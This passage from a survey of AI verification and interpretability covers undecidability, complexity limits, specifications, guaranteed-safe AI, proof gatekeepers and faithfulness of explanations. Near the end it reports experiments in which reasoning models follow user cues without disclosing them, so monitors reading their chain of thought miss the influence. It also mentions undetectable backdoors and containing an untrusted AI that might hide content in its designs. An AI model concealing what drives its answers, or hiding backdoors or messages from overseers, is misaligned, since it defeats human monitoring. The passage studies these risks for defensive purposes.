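Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. It defines a program as safe if it gives an output for every input. The update rule keeps the program's output for the input 0 and makes the program run forever on every other input. Every program is unsafe after such an update, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can predict the result without computation. The theorem remains true only because no algorithm can decide whether the present version of an arbitrary program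 is safe.

The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the new version first searches the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on for one where the old version outputs 0, and only then behaves like the old version. The old version might output 0 on input t if some other program has stopped within t steps, and 1 otherwise. This old version always gives an output, but predicting whether the search will end requires solving the halting problem. A developer could refuse updates of this kind. Other rules are harmless. If each update adds 1 to every output, the system's behaviour never stops changing, but it still gives an output for every input. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers limit the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes.

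Two other arguments in the paper have similar gaps. One is that a second AI cannot supervise the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be equally general and would need a supervisor of its own. The paper's proof assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself. A small, fixed program that checks proofs, like the one for the verifier Marabou, does not rewrite itself and can be far simpler than the system that produced the proofs. The other argument uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite hardware configurations. But an engineer only needs a certificate for the configuration in use, and according to the paper, whether the property holds for a single configuration is decidable.

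### A fixed network is a finite object

Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on running time or memory. A fixed feed-forward network performs the same finite number of steps on every input. If its inputs are numbers with finite precision, there are only finitely many of them, and in principle someone could run the network on them all, which makes every property of its input-output function decidable. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the same point about deployed language models, which read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. The obstacle to checking these models is the amount of computation required.

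Verification can still require an impractical amount of computation. A collision-avoidance network with five 32-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. Verifiers can handle it because they check whole regions of inputs at once, even though the general problem is NP-complete. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Großmann also cites a 2026 result that verifying even simple properties of one class of transformers, in which each attention head picks out a single position, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the hardest cases can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Theorists have proved that no fast method exists for EXPSPACE-complete problems, while the question is still open for NP-complete ones.

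Undecidability becomes relevant when a model runs in a loop. With unlimited storage, an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them back could carry out any computation, and so could an agent that writes and runs programs or retrains itself. Real storage is finite, so strictly speaking the agent's behaviour is decidable too, but one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, which is too many to check.

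Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the surrounding system carefully. If they limit the number of steps an agent can take, the question of what it might do becomes finite again. If the bank's own software refuses any payment without a signed approval, engineers can verify that software without analysing the agent. This works for precise rules about particular actions, but not for a broad requirement such as "do no harm". Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no monitor can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Großmann also describes language models, constructed by Ball and colleagues, for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

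### Accepting only what comes with a proof

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must give a verdict on every program, but a buyer can reject every system that comes without a proof of safety. Compilers for many programming languages already reject any program whose use of data types they cannot verify, including some that would run correctly, and programmers learn to write programs that pass. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Nobody can check arbitrary models, but developers can build systems from operations already proved safe, with an architecture that guarantees the system will halt.

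The policy gives up completeness. Agarwal describes the choice as a trilemma between soundness, completeness (here, never rejecting a good system) and speed. A checker can have any two:

| What the checker has | Example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Reluplex | It may take exponentially long |
| Soundness and speed | Bound propagation | It rejects some networks that have the property |
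| Completeness and speed | Approving every system | It approves bad systems too |

Agarwal's argument that a fast, sound checker must be incomplete applies to people who only test a system's outputs, so it does not limit verifiers, who read the weights. The argument uses a classifier that outputs 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 is above a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when x lies between these values, so a tester who tries no input in that gap cannot tell them apart. Someone who can see the model's parameters only has to compare θ with 0.05. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that an evolving system can deceive every bounded verification scheme has the same restriction, because its proof assumes that the verifier sees only the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs.

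Rejecting unproved systems answers the objection from undecidability, but it can sacrifice a lot of usefulness. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a system which must attach a proof before each action cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long to check. Networks trained for easy verification lose accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 results showed. Developers have no proof of most of the properties that buyers want from a large language model or a runway camera, so a buyer who insisted on proof would have to do without these components. How much usefulness is lost depends on which useful systems developers can supply with proofs, and no theorem settles that.

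### How hard it is to explain one decision

Questions about explanations of a fixed network are all decidable, so for comprehensibility too the limit is cost. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured how interpretable a type of model is by how much computation it takes to answer questions about its decisions. One question asks for the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of inputs that fixes a decision. For a model M with yes-or-no inputs, a particular input x and a number k, the exact form is:

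Is there a set S of at most k inputs such that M(y) = M(x) for every y that agrees with x on S?

For example, a drone might use its camera by day and its radar at night to decide whether to keep flying. It continues if the sensor in use reports a clear path. If it is day and both sensors report a clear path, the drone continues. Guaranteeing that decision requires fixing at least one input, because the drone sometimes stops. The table covers the other candidate sets of inputs. Its last column leaves out unrealistic combinations, assuming that the camera never reports a clear path at night.

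| Facts held fixed | Could the drone still stop? | Could it stop on a realistic input? |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | yes, if the camera reports an obstacle | yes |
| Camera clear | yes, at night if the radar reports an obstacle | no |
| Radar clear | yes, in daylight if the camera reports an obstacle | yes |
| Daylight and camera clear | no | no |
| Daylight and radar clear | yes, if the camera reports an obstacle | yes |
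| Camera clear and radar clear | no | no |

Over all inputs, two sets tie for smallest, with two members each. One does not include daylight, even though daylight determines which sensor the drone uses.

With three inputs, checking every set against every combination of the remaining inputs takes at most 3³ = 27 runs of the model. With 30 inputs, it takes up to 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. One has to find a set and then confirm that no combination of the other inputs changes the answer. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for a general ReLU network, the second step alone is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. The full problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still, so even a computer that could solve any 3-SAT puzzle instantly would probably have no fast way to find the smallest set.

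Networks are hard to explain because they can imitate any logical circuit. If the inputs are 0 or 1, for example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is "x₁ and x₂". Any hard question about circuits therefore becomes a hard question about networks. Greater depth adds to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption, finding the fewest inputs that must change to reverse a decision is harder, in a more refined sense, for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, at least when the weights have few digits. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small sufficient set is already hard with a single hidden layer.

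#### When only realistic inputs count

In the drone example, leaving out unrealistic inputs gives a shorter and more useful explanation, "the camera reports a clear path". In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied what excluding such inputs requires. Their example is a decision tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. A set of pixels may determine the tree's answer as long as the whole image shows a zero or a one, but not if the remaining pixels can turn the image into part of a cat. To exclude such images, developers can use a detector, a second model that judges whether an input is realistic. Recognising every realistic image is usually much harder than telling a zero from a one, so the detector may have to be a neural network.

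Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector of unrealistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. Two problems that are fast to solve without a detector become hard when the detector is a neural network. Finding the fewest features that would reverse a decision tree's decision becomes NP-complete, and finding the smallest set of features that fixes a linear model's decision becomes as hard as it is for a general neural network. Finding the fewest features that would reverse a linear model's decision is NP-complete even with a linear detector. These results weaken the case for simple models, because their explanations are fast to compute only if unrealistic inputs count too. This matters less for tables of data, where a few explicit rules may be enough to exclude impossible combinations.

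### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for explanations inside the network, has similar limits. Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all the others are removed. A local circuit has to do this for one known input, and a global circuit for every possible input. Finding a local circuit below a given size is NP-complete. The global version is in a harder class, along with finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes a network's decision. Both problems remain hard for networks with few layers, and under standard assumptions, fast methods cannot reliably find even circuits close to the smallest size. It is also hard to find a few neurons whose removal changes the output, or neurons that every sufficient circuit must contain.

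Some more modest tasks take little computation. One is finding neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample, which helps to explain why researchers can label neurons in models with billions of weights. Another is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A researcher can switch off neurons one after another until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. That neuron is essential to the remaining circuit, but the others in it may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes parts of a network when doing so has little effect, often finds circuits of this kind. This would explain why the circuits it finds tend to be larger than necessary and can fail on new inputs.

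Hard tasks can also become feasible on a small scale. Checking that a behaviour survives whichever few neurons are removed from a chosen group is hard in general. But a group of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets, so a computer can try them all.

### What worst-case results mean for one trained model

A hardness result describes how the computation a task requires grows across an infinite family of models. It implies that no tool can be both fast and correct for every network, unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. A regulator therefore cannot require a verifier or an explanation method that always finishes in reasonable time, and a vendor who advertises one is mistaken. The result does not imply that a particular trained network is among the hard cases. For example, some verifiers solved every random 3-SAT puzzle in the 2026 competition, although nobody knows a fast method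 for all such puzzles.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives another example. Proving that one of a model's inputs can be removed without changing any decision is coNP-complete in general. Simas nevertheless gave an exact answer for a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier is a decision tree whose leaves divide these combinations into boxes with one prediction each, and comparing pairs of boxes was enough to show that it needs 15 of the 16 blocks. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, so a developer who relied on those images could have removed four blocks too many.

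It is less clear whether large trained networks have a structure that makes them easy to analyse. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis may miss what determines difficulty in practice, and they do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. Adolfi and colleagues think trained networks could in principle be easier to analyse than the worst case, but they think the evidence up to 2025 was against this, because existing circuit-finding methods often gave conflicting or unfaithful results. Work continues on better methods, including automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026).

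The difficulty of a proof also depends on who chose the network. A developer who wants a certificate can pick a design and training method that make the proof easy, as with neural additive models. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can deliberately make the network hard to verify, for example by planting a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A buyer who did not train the component therefore has less reason than its developer to expect an easy proof.

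## Can the property be written down precisely?

Rice's theorem and the hardness results concern properties that someone has already stated. Stating the property is a separate problem, and a correct certificate may still not guarantee what the buyer wanted. The six views depend on precise statements to different degrees. A verifier needs a specification that a computer can check, while a tester only needs a reliable way to recognise a failure. Safety engineers can argue parts of an assurance case in ordinary language, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to find faults that no specification covers. The case for proof therefore weakens most if the properties people care about are hard to define exactly.

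### Changes that a person would not notice

Local robustness within a distance ε is a proxy for a less precise requirement, that the network should give the same answer whenever a person would see the same thing.

Suppose ε is 8 of the 255 brightness levels. If a slightly longer exposure makes every pixel 10 levels brighter, a person will notice little or nothing, but the new image lies outside the certified set. Moving a picture of very narrow black and white stripes sideways by one stripe changes every pixel by 255 levels, but a person would still see the same stripes.

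The specification can also demand too much. In thick fog, a runway might be only 5 levels brighter than the ground around it. An attacker who darkens the runway by 5 levels stays within the limit, and the runway vanishes from the image. A certificate for the original image would then prove that the network reports a runway in an image that doesn't show one.

Developers can extend the specification with exact rules for brightness, shifts and rotations. But nobody has a complete list of the changes that people overlook, and the list would depend on who is looking and for how long.

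Text has the same problem. Search systems represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat texts with similar embeddings as similar in meaning. For this to work, an edit that changes the meaning should change the embedding more than a rewording that preserves it. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested this condition on material from HotpotQA, a public set of questions. It held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs, but for only 20 to 30 percent of short queries chosen to be difficult. We could therefore infer little about the meaning of a short query from a certificate about distances between embeddings. Koomullil's certificates also assume, without proof, that people have correctly judged which rewordings preserve the meaning.

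### Fairness definitions that conflict

Fairness has several definitions that a computer can check, but they can contradict each other. Suppose a court uses software to label some defendants as high-risk. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants go on to reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 do. The table shows how the software treats group A, followed by three versions of how it might treat group B. Each version matches group A on a different definition of fairness:

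| | Group A | Group B: same error rates | Group B: label means the same | Group B: same share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, reoffend | 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| High-risk label, do not reoffend | 10 | 16 | 4 | 34 |
| Share of reoffenders with the label | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with the label | 20% | 20% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Share of those with the label who reoffend | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
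| Share of the whole group with the label | 50% | 32% | 20% | 50% |

In the first version, the software makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a defendant from group B who gets the label is much less likely to reoffend than one from group A who gets it. The second version fixes this, but among defendants who would not reoffend, those from group A are now four times as likely to get the label as those from group B. The third version gives the label to half of each group, and most of those in group B who get it would not reoffend.

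Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless the software stops making mistakes. If a fraction p of a group reoffends, and the software labels a fraction t of the reoffenders and f of the others, then the share of labelled people who reoffend is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If t and f are the same in both groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher p, unless f is zero or the label is useless because t is zero. Even software that made no errors would label 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, which violates the third definition.

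A verifier could prove that suitable software meets any of these definitions. Someone still has to choose which definition to use, and that choice depends on whose interests matter most. Defendants who would not reoffend have reason to care about the error rates, while a judge needs to know what the label means.

### Stand-ins for comprehensibility

Comprehensibility depends on the reader, so developers who want a formal requirement use a measurable stand-in such as the length of a rule, the number of nonzero weights or the size of a circuit. A component can meet a limit on any of these without anyone understanding it.

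The length of a rule depends on which inputs it can use. Any loan model becomes a single short rule if its developer adds an input called "score", computes it with a large neural network, and approves every applicant whose score is above 0.5. An inspector could forbid computed inputs, but would then have to reject useful ones such as debt as a share of income.

Sparsity and small size help more, but they don't guarantee understanding either. Most of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse transformer had no short description that passed the test, and ARC could not fully explain a network with only 432 parameters.

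The definition from Muggleton's group, which tests people on new cases, is precise and much closer to what buyers want. But it makes the guarantee statistical, and developers would need new participants each time they retrained the component.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" make the specification one of three required parts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one whose safety guarantee is quantitative and comes from:

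- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, one can only verify how outputs depend on inputs, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain region. To prove that the aircraft don't collide, one also has to describe how they move, as Bak and Tran did. The AI system can remain opaque, because the verifier can check its individual outputs instead of its weights.

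World models and specifications vary in rigor. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from none, through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties fall in between, and engineers already write these routinely for robots and medical devices.

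"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest substituting simpler conditions where possible, or using several specifications at once.

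A model can also include people without predicting what each person will do. It can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of it. For a self-driving car, the model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof then requires no model of the pedestrian's psychology, but the car may have to brake for many people who don't intend to step into the road.

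The world model may of course be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the system is really safe throughout. With an error chance of one in a million per second, this is 99 percent after 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, but only 37 percent after a million seconds, or about 12 days. A long guarantee therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

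In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a stricter regime in which powerful hardware will not run any program that lacks a proof of compliance. For example, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without proofs of safety. They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful methods, rewrite them as code and prove the code correct. They argue mainly that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and that anyone can check a proof with little computation and without trusting whoever produced it.

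### Objections about the physical world

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and premises about the physical world are approximations. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used verification software to rule out certain internal faults in the onboard program. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

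Critics argue that the most ambitious examples require models far beyond current science. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from. Even with a finished proof about a synthesis machine, a buyer would have to confirm that their machine matches the one in the proof.

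Defenders reply, as they do to Rice's theorem, that engineers can design systems whose properties are provable. They add that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have well-tested models of fluids, structures and circuits. The property can also be narrower. For example, a synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens.

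This reply works for the machine with the list, because comparing sequences is an exact task. The check would block an order for smallpox. But it replaces "harmless" with "not on the list", so a newly designed pathogen would pass. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help much either if nobody can use them to compute what a virus will do to a patient.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that relying on a world model moves the problem without solving it, because developers must still convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports verified software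 and wants formal methods in a broader portfolio, but he doubts that programs people can analyse by hand can compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts an unstated model instead, but it doesn't show that the explicit model will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But causing harm generally takes less knowledge than ruling it out, because a verifier has to cover every plan an attacker might use, and the attacker needs only one that works.

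### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple directed until 2026 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

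Much of this plan has changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency stopped funding specialised AI systems for the programme because it expected general models to acquire the necessary skills. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, the new director, Nora Ammann, writes that the £18 million set aside for that work went to verification tools instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The agency cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity first. The programme ends in 2027.

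ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. Cybersecurity also suits the method because its requirements are unusually easy to state. One example, from Tegmark and Omohundro, is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A US defence programme set a precedent, with verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstanding sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

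Dalrymple now describes a more limited goal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he proposes keeping an untrusted AI in a secure container and releasing only the software or designs that it has proved correct. To prevent the AI from hiding anything in a design, the specification would include perhaps 50 tiebreakers, so that only one answer could satisfy it. He guesses that tasks with such specifications generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP, which would mean that the method would not apply to most of the economy. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports his warning that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

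### When AI writes the proof

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. They considered the last two the hard ones and wanted people to keep control of the specification. AI has since become very good at finding proofs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose kernel, a small program, checks every logical step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers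 accepted it. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, which addresses the worry about faulty verifiers. OpenAI also wrote its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

To trust the result, someone had to read the statement, but not the 17 million lines. The Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s that is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Suppose the statement mistakenly covered only values of s whose imaginary part lies between −14 and 14. It would be trivially true, because the only zeros in that range are the excluded ones, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

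The communities therefore certified the statement as well as the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they used two independent comparison tools to confirm that the proved statement was identical to the definition already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared. The certificate depends on a few lines that people with no stake in the proof had written and examined.

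Few engineering requirements are defined as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on since the nineteenth century. "Harmful advice", for example, has no comparable definition that a prover could use. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and her programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases in specifications. AI provers do not remove the worst-case computational difficulty of verifying a trained network, and some properties of networks may have no short proof. But for ordinary software and components designed to be verifiable, a correct specification is becoming harder to obtain than a proof.

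A specification for a large system may become too long for people to review. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem with AI-written mathematics questions that people can no longer assess as a whole. In their method, AI critics look for specific defects, such as two incompatible readings of a question, and people settle disputed claims one at a time. Reviewers could examine specifications in the same way. But as Marro and colleagues stress, surviving criticism does not show that an answer is correct, and it would not show that a specification is correct either.

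The Riemann proof also shows that certifying a result is different from understanding it. Even Alpöge does not yet understand all its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it exceedingly likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had by then posted a draft explanation of its methods for other mathematicians. A safety proof of this kind might satisfy a buyer who only wants to know that a component never issues a forbidden command, but it would be of little use to an accident investigator who wants to know how the component works.

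### Meeting a rule and being right about the world

A proof checker cannot compare a language model's text about the world with the facts, so Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, leaves the model unverified and certifies the calculations around it. He attempts only what he calls computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated rule given certain inputs. He does not attempt semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal argument is correct.

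One of them is for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into claims, and a model judges whether the documents support each claim, contradict it, do both or do neither. Ordinary code then adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer if the total is above a threshold. Koomullil proved in Lean that this check always blocks answers above the threshold.

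Suppose a medical answer contains 20 equally weighted claims, of which the documents support 19. The twentieth says that a drug is safe for a patient's level of kidney function, and the drug's label contradicts it. A system that reports only support would score the answer at 95 percent. If the gate's threshold for contradictions is 2 percent, it blocks the answer, because the contradicted claim carries 5 percent of the weight. The proof guarantees that the arithmetic is correct and that the gate blocks the answer, but not that the model interpreted the label correctly or that the label is right.

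In a test on HotpotQA, the gate caught every contradiction that Koomullil planted and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6 percent to catch them all. Koomullil revised the hypotheses and the test protocol after earlier runs, so these figures may somewhat overstate the gate's performance.

Another certificate covers agents that take actions on a computer. The agent proposes an action, and a small checked program allows it only if it satisfies written conditions. In a test with files, the program blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, short of his 95 percent target, and no harmless ones. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28 percent of the unsafe actions. The proofs held throughout, but the conditions did not cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions. A developer could use the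 log to see which conditions to extend, close those gaps, and then look for others.

Koomullil acknowledges that his framework cannot detect some false answers. If the retrieved documents are corrupted and the model repeats the same falsehood every time, the claims agree with the documents and with one another, and the answer can pass every check.

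## Does the explanation match what the model computes?

Koomullil's certificates leave the language model opaque. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain the model and base guarantees on the explanation, which works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model computes. Faithfulness is separate from comprehensibility. A printout of every weight is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader, while "the network recognises dogs by their snouts" is easy to understand but may be wrong. Verifiers and statistical testers don't need explanations, and someone who reads a short rule list is reading the model itself. But an auditor who relies on a clear but false explanation of an opaque model may stop looking for faults that remain.

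### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the answer's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. By 2018 researchers had many refinements and often chose between them by looking at the maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and recomputed the map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

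The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however many layers were random. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Part of the problem is that some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the map shows the outline of the digit even if the network is random. Randomising the top layers quickly scrambled which pixels these methods showed as counting for or against the answer, but a person looking at the map would mostly notice the familiar shape. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge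 detector, which has no access to the network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

These tests can rule out a method, but passing them does not show that a method is faithful, because a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Attributions that answer a different question

SHAP (the method based on Shapley values) and a related method, Integrated Gradients, give each input a number for its contribution to the output. People often prefer them because they satisfy two mathematical conditions. Completeness means that the numbers add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline set of comparison inputs. Linearity means that in an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, each input's number depends only on its own curve.

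Suppose a loan model depends only on an applicant's credit score. It outputs 0.2 at a score of 300, which Integrated Gradients uses as the baseline, and 0.5 at the applicant's score of 600. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, whether the model's output rises, stays level or falls just above 600. An applicant who takes the positive attribution as advice to raise their score might therefore lower their chances of approval.

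Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this happens generally. Pick any behaviour near an input and any attribution value. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains a model with both, because the model can behave as required near the input and make up the difference further away. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough. Now suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Let a be the probability of correctly confirming the behaviour and b the probability of correctly ruling it out, each for the least favourable model. Then

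a + b ≤ 1

which a person could achieve by tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables or images. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output responded to small changes in the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables, the plain gradient and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input could do better, but on images every method was close to chance.

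The attributions correctly report how the output differs from an average, but people use them to answer questions about what would happen if an input changed. In one clinical study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers concluded that certain eligibility criteria for a trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit because their Shapley values were near zero. That conclusion does not follow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model many times with the input changed. This is less elegant and takes more computation, but each run shows the model's actual output for a changed input. The attributions do answer such questions for linear models, so the practitioners who told Fresz and colleagues that they doubted SHAP had most reason to doubt it for neural networks.

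### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is the easiest explanation of a model to read, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. But the model has learned to produce this text, so it may leave out what determined the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Models that used a hint often did not mention it. These hints were part of the question, but an agent also takes in information from emails, files and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to these sources, using 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

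One of their scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns that the user is liberal or conservative, either from the user's message or from the result of a tool call. The cue may be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model took no firm side without the cue. They then measured two rates:

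- the cue-following rate F, the share of answers that take the user's side;
- the disclosure rate D, the share of those answers whose reasoning states an intention to suit the user's preference.

The share of all answers that follow the cue without disclosing it is F × (1 − D). If half the answers follow the cue (F = 0.5) and 60 percent of those disclose it (D = 0.6), this share is 20 percent.

Averaged over the models, between 43 and 58 percent of answers followed the cue in each condition. Every model disclosed the cue's influence less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference in disclosure rates between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of all answers that followed the cue without disclosing it was also higher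 for tool results in every model, and instructions did not reliably close that gap. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mainly because undisclosed cue-following became more common with user messages.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the reasoning. The second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more disclosure in every model than the main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it confirmed both patterns. A low rate means that a monitor reading the text would miss the influence, and agents get much of their information in the ways that the models disclosed least. Low disclosure does not prove that the reasoning is false, however, because Gema and colleagues measured whether the text reports a decision and did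 not test what caused the answer.

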